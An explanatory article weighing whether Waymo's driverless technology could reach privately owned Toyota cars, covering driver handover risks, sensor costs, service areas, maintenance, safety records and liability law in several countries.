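Waymo once planned to offer driver assistance itself. Around 2012, when it was still a Google project, its managers thought they could get to market quickly with a car that drove itself on highways and handed back control in difficult moments. In 2013 they filmed Google employees using such a system at up to 56 mph. The employees napped, put on makeup and fiddled with their phones, according to Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017). John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, called the results "pretty scary" and said people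 struggled to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness". The company dropped the idea within days of the napping incident.

Toyota's researchers had the same worry. In Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2017 CES* (2017), Pratt warned that drivers who trust a Level 2 system too much stop paying attention. He thought this might get worse as the system improved, because drivers would have to take over less often. He also doubted Level 3. At 65 mph a car covers about 100 feet a second, so a system that gives its driver 15 seconds' warning has to detect a problem about 1,500 feet ahead.

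Toyota responded by developing Guardian alongside Chauffeur. Guardian steps in only in an emergency. This reverses the usual Level 2 arrangement, because the system monitors the driver, who has no reason to stop paying attention. Guardian is only partly the opposite of Waymo's choice, since Toyota was also pursuing full autonomy through Chauffeur, which used basically the same perception and planning software. Pratt (2019) later wrote that Guardian could also run alongside another company's Level 4 system as a check on it. Toyota could in theory pair Guardian with the Waymo Driver, though the companies have not announced such a plan.

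Waymo raised a different objection to driver assistance in August 2026. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that "simply improving a driver-assist system (L2) for full autonomy is a false summit". It argues that a system matures only when it is solely responsible for driving, because human supervisors smooth over the situations it most needs to learn from. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai wrote the post to counter the idea that AI offers a shortcut to safe self-driving. Axios added that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo, which has a long head start in testing.

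A company that already has a driverless car could still sell a simpler Level 2 system, since the lesson is about how to develop a driverless car. On Cheeky Pint, Dmitri Dolgov said a developer could take an off-the-shelf vision-language model, train it to produce driving paths instead of text, and get a car that drives "pretty darn well" in normal conditions. He said this was orders of magnitude short of what a driverless car needs, but for driver assistance "maybe that's all you need to do".

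The 2013 tests are a more serious obstacle because they are about how people behave when a car drives well. Waymo's software now drives far better than it did then, and by Pratt's reasoning that would make a supervising owner less attentive. Cameras that check whether the driver is watching the road would help. A Guardian-style product would avoid most of the problem and still count as the "driver assistance" the companies named in April 2025. But it would probably be harder to sell at a high price, since the owner would still do all the driving.

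### What the equipment costs

The sixth-generation Waymo Driver has 13 cameras, six radars and four lidars, which measure distance with laser pulses. It also has microphones that pick up sirens. Waymo (2024) published these numbers itself, so they are reliable. The previous generation had 29 cameras and five lidars. Waymo (2026) explains that its new 17-megapixel cameras let it use fewer cameras, and that lidar and radar have become cheaper across the car industry.

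The price is much less certain. Electrek's *Waymo begins fully autonomous ops with 6th-gen Driver, targets 1M weekly rides* reported that the hardware should cost less than $20,000 on top of the vehicle, but cited only its own earlier article. New Mobility News' *Waymo scales up its driverless cars with cheaper hardware* (2026) attributes the figure to Waymo, but Waymo's own post about the same launch promised lower costs without giving a number. Dolgov has said only that the hardware costs about as much as a "fancy" driver-assistance system.

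Morgan Stanley's estimate for the sixth-generation equipment is more than four times as high, at about $85,000, according to Molla in *What Waymo’s new van means for Tesla*. The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build* cites the bank's total of $125,000 for an Ojai, but puts the base vehicle at $38,000 and the hardware at under $20,000, which add up to less than $58,000. Installation and import duties may explain some of the gap, or the lower figure may assume mass production. The $20,000 figure is safest treated as a target that Waymo has not publicly confirmed.

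Even at that price, the equipment suits a taxi much better than a private car. In March 2026 Waymo had about 3,000 cars, which together drove over 4 million miles a week, according to Dolgov. Waymo has published the same mileage. That works out at some 69,000 miles per car a year. As an illustration, suppose that the equipment lasts five years in either kind of car and that a private owner drives 12,000 miles a year:

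| Price of the equipment | Cost per mile in a robotaxi | Cost per mile in a private car |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 (reported target) | 6 cents | 33 cents |
| $85,000 (Morgan Stanley's estimate) | 25 cents | $1.42 |

These figures leave out interest, repairs and staff. The mileage per car is only approximate because the fleet was growing quickly, from about 2,500 cars in February to 4,000 in October, with 20,000 planned by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Five years of taxi work would mean nearly 350,000 miles, and the equipment may not last that long. Because almost half of Waymo's recent miles in California had no rider aboard, the 6 cents would be closer to 11 cents for each mile with a passenger, which is still a third of what the private owner would pay.

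Keeping the car for 12 years would bring the $20,000 down to about 14 cents a mile, provided the sensors lasted and Waymo kept updating the software. But people don't usually judge a car by its cost per mile. Over five years, $20,000 is about $11 a day, which someone with a two-hour commute might gladly pay to sleep or work on the way. At Morgan Stanley's figure, the cost would be $47 a day, and the market would be tiny.

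### Where the car could drive itself

Owners would reach the edge of Waymo's service area whenever they left town, while robotaxi passengers seldom notice it because the app won't offer them a ride beyond it. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, relays Bloomberg's estimates of the area Waymo covers in each city. The twelve largest fleets on the list served roughly 3,900 square kilometres (1,500 square miles) in total, well under 0.1% of the contiguous United States. Waymo is expanding quickly, though. In October it was adding nearly 250 square miles in five places within a week, according to Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

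Waymo's cars use a stored map of the service area along with their sensors, so the computer's processing power can go to whatever is new, such as a detour. Waymo has to keep the map current, which is easier where hundreds of its cars drive the same streets. Waymo's chief product officer, Saswat Panigrahi, said in McKinsey's *The inflection point has arrived* that the company's staff also meet local officials and test the system with police and fire vehicles in every city.

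The cost of this preparation is a problem for Dolgov's idea of private cars for places with too few trips for taxis. In Los Angeles, Waymo can spread the cost over a huge number of rides, but in Ketchikan it might have to recover the cost from a few dozen owners. For now, the most likely buyers live in or near cities that have Waymo's taxis, so they have the least need to own a self-driving car.

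The owner would have to take over driving at the edge of the service area, which would bring back the handover problem Google saw in 2013. It should be milder this time, because the boundary is on the map, so the system can give plenty of warning, and a Level 4 car has to be able to stop safely if its owner is asleep.

### Cleaning, repairs and remote help

Waymo's robotaxis return to a depot by themselves when they need charging or cleaning, and people there do both jobs by hand. After a ride, an AI model that runs outside the car checks the cabin for mess and forgotten phones. Waymo also uses outside firms for charging and maintenance. Electrek reported that Waymo gave the Ojai an interior that is easier to clean and a modular design that simplifies repairs.

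Owners can clean and charge the car themselves, but the sensors are harder to maintain. Built-in systems clean off rain and road grime, but a scrape in a car park could knock a lidar out of alignment without leaving an obvious mark. Depot staff can inspect a car every day, whereas many owners rarely check theirs. A private version would therefore have to test its own sensors and disable self-driving if it detected a fault. Toyota's dealers would need the training and equipment to fix the fault. Waymo has no comparable repair network, which is one of the more practical reasons for it to want a carmaker as a partner.

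Waymo's staff also help cars remotely when they get stuck or their software can't work out how to proceed. Hubbard reported that they did so 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. At that rate, a private car driven 12,000 miles a year would need help about 59 times, or more than once a week. A million such cars would need roughly as much help every day as Waymo's staff gave in California in the whole quarter. The rate may well fall as the software improves, but someone would still have to pay for the staff, probably owners through a subscription on top of the price of the car.

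### Whether the safety record would carry over

Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. It calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas. Dolgov's "20x safer" is presumably based on this figure, since 95% fewer crashes is one-twentieth of the human rate.

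An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also favoured Waymo, though by a smaller margin and on a broader measure. It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers.

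The results are impressive, but they reflect how Waymo runs its fleet as well as how its software drives. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo can also suspend service, as it did in five American cities in 2026 after a software patch failed to keep cars from driving into standing water, The Next Web reported. That year it also kept its cars off freeways for more than two months. Waymo loses fares when it suspends a taxi service, but suspending self-driving in private cars would disable a feature that owners had paid thousands of dollars for, and they would press Waymo to restore it.

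A private Toyota with the full set of sensors, good maintenance and the same service area should be about as safe as the taxis while it drives itself. The further it departed from those conditions, the less the taxis' safety record would apply, and it would hardly apply to a Level 2 Toyota.

### Who answers for a crash

California's rules allow a private Level 4 car in principle. Britain has passed a law that provides for privately used self-driving cars but has not yet brought the full system into force. Japan's rules give an ordinary owner no practical way to use one.

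California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues self-driving permits to manufacturers, and its rules cover cars for sale or lease as well as fleets. In 2023 it allowed Mercedes-Benz to offer private customers a Level 3 system for use on certain highways. Toyota or Waymo would need a permit for a Level 4 version and would have to show that it could pay $5 million in damages. After a crash, the courts would apply ordinary negligence and product liability law, so the owner and the manufacturer might each blame the other.

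Britain has the clearest rules on who is responsible when a privately owned car drives itself. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates the victim when an insured car causes a crash while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also makes a company responsible for how the system drives, and generally protects the person at the wheel, the "user-in-charge", from prosecution for it. But that person must stay ready to take over when asked, so they cannot sleep. A car that travels without such a person needs a licensed operator, which makes it hard for a family to send an empty car to collect the children. In 2025 the government said it planned to have the full legal framework in place in the second half of 2027.

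In Japan, driverless Level 4 operation has required a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission since April 2023. The applicant must submit an operating plan and appoint someone to supervise the cars. A taxi company can do that, and the planned bZ4X fleet fits the scheme well, but a household could hardly do so. Japan has allowed private Level 3 cars since 2020. Its law generally makes the owner, or whoever else controls the car's use, liable for injuries, and the insurer may then pursue the manufacturer. Toyota could therefore sell a Level 3 car in Japan much more easily than a Level 4 one.

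### Tesla and General Motors

*Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) pointed out that owners who used Full Self-Driving, Tesla's supervised system, were still legally responsible for their cars in August 2026. Tesla hopes to improve the system until nobody has to supervise it, an approach Waymo calls a false summit. Its cars use only cameras, which keeps the hardware cheap. If Tesla succeeds, a software update could make its customers' existing cars driverless, which Toyota and Waymo cannot match. But in February Electrek reported that even Tesla's own robotaxis in Austin and San Francisco still ran mostly under supervision, and Tesla seems unlikely to remove supervision from customers' cars before it does so for its robotaxis.

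General Motors has been more specific about private cars than Toyota and Waymo. In October 2025 it announced that it would introduce "eyes-off" driving in 2028, starting with the Cadillac Escalade IQ, a large electric SUV. The owner would be able to look away from the road, which makes the system at least Level 3. GM's existing hands-free system, Super Cruise, requires the driver to keep watching. GM plans to use lidar and radar as well as cameras, and can draw on work from its abandoned Cruise robotaxis. Its first eyes-off system is for highways and would not take an owner from door to door.
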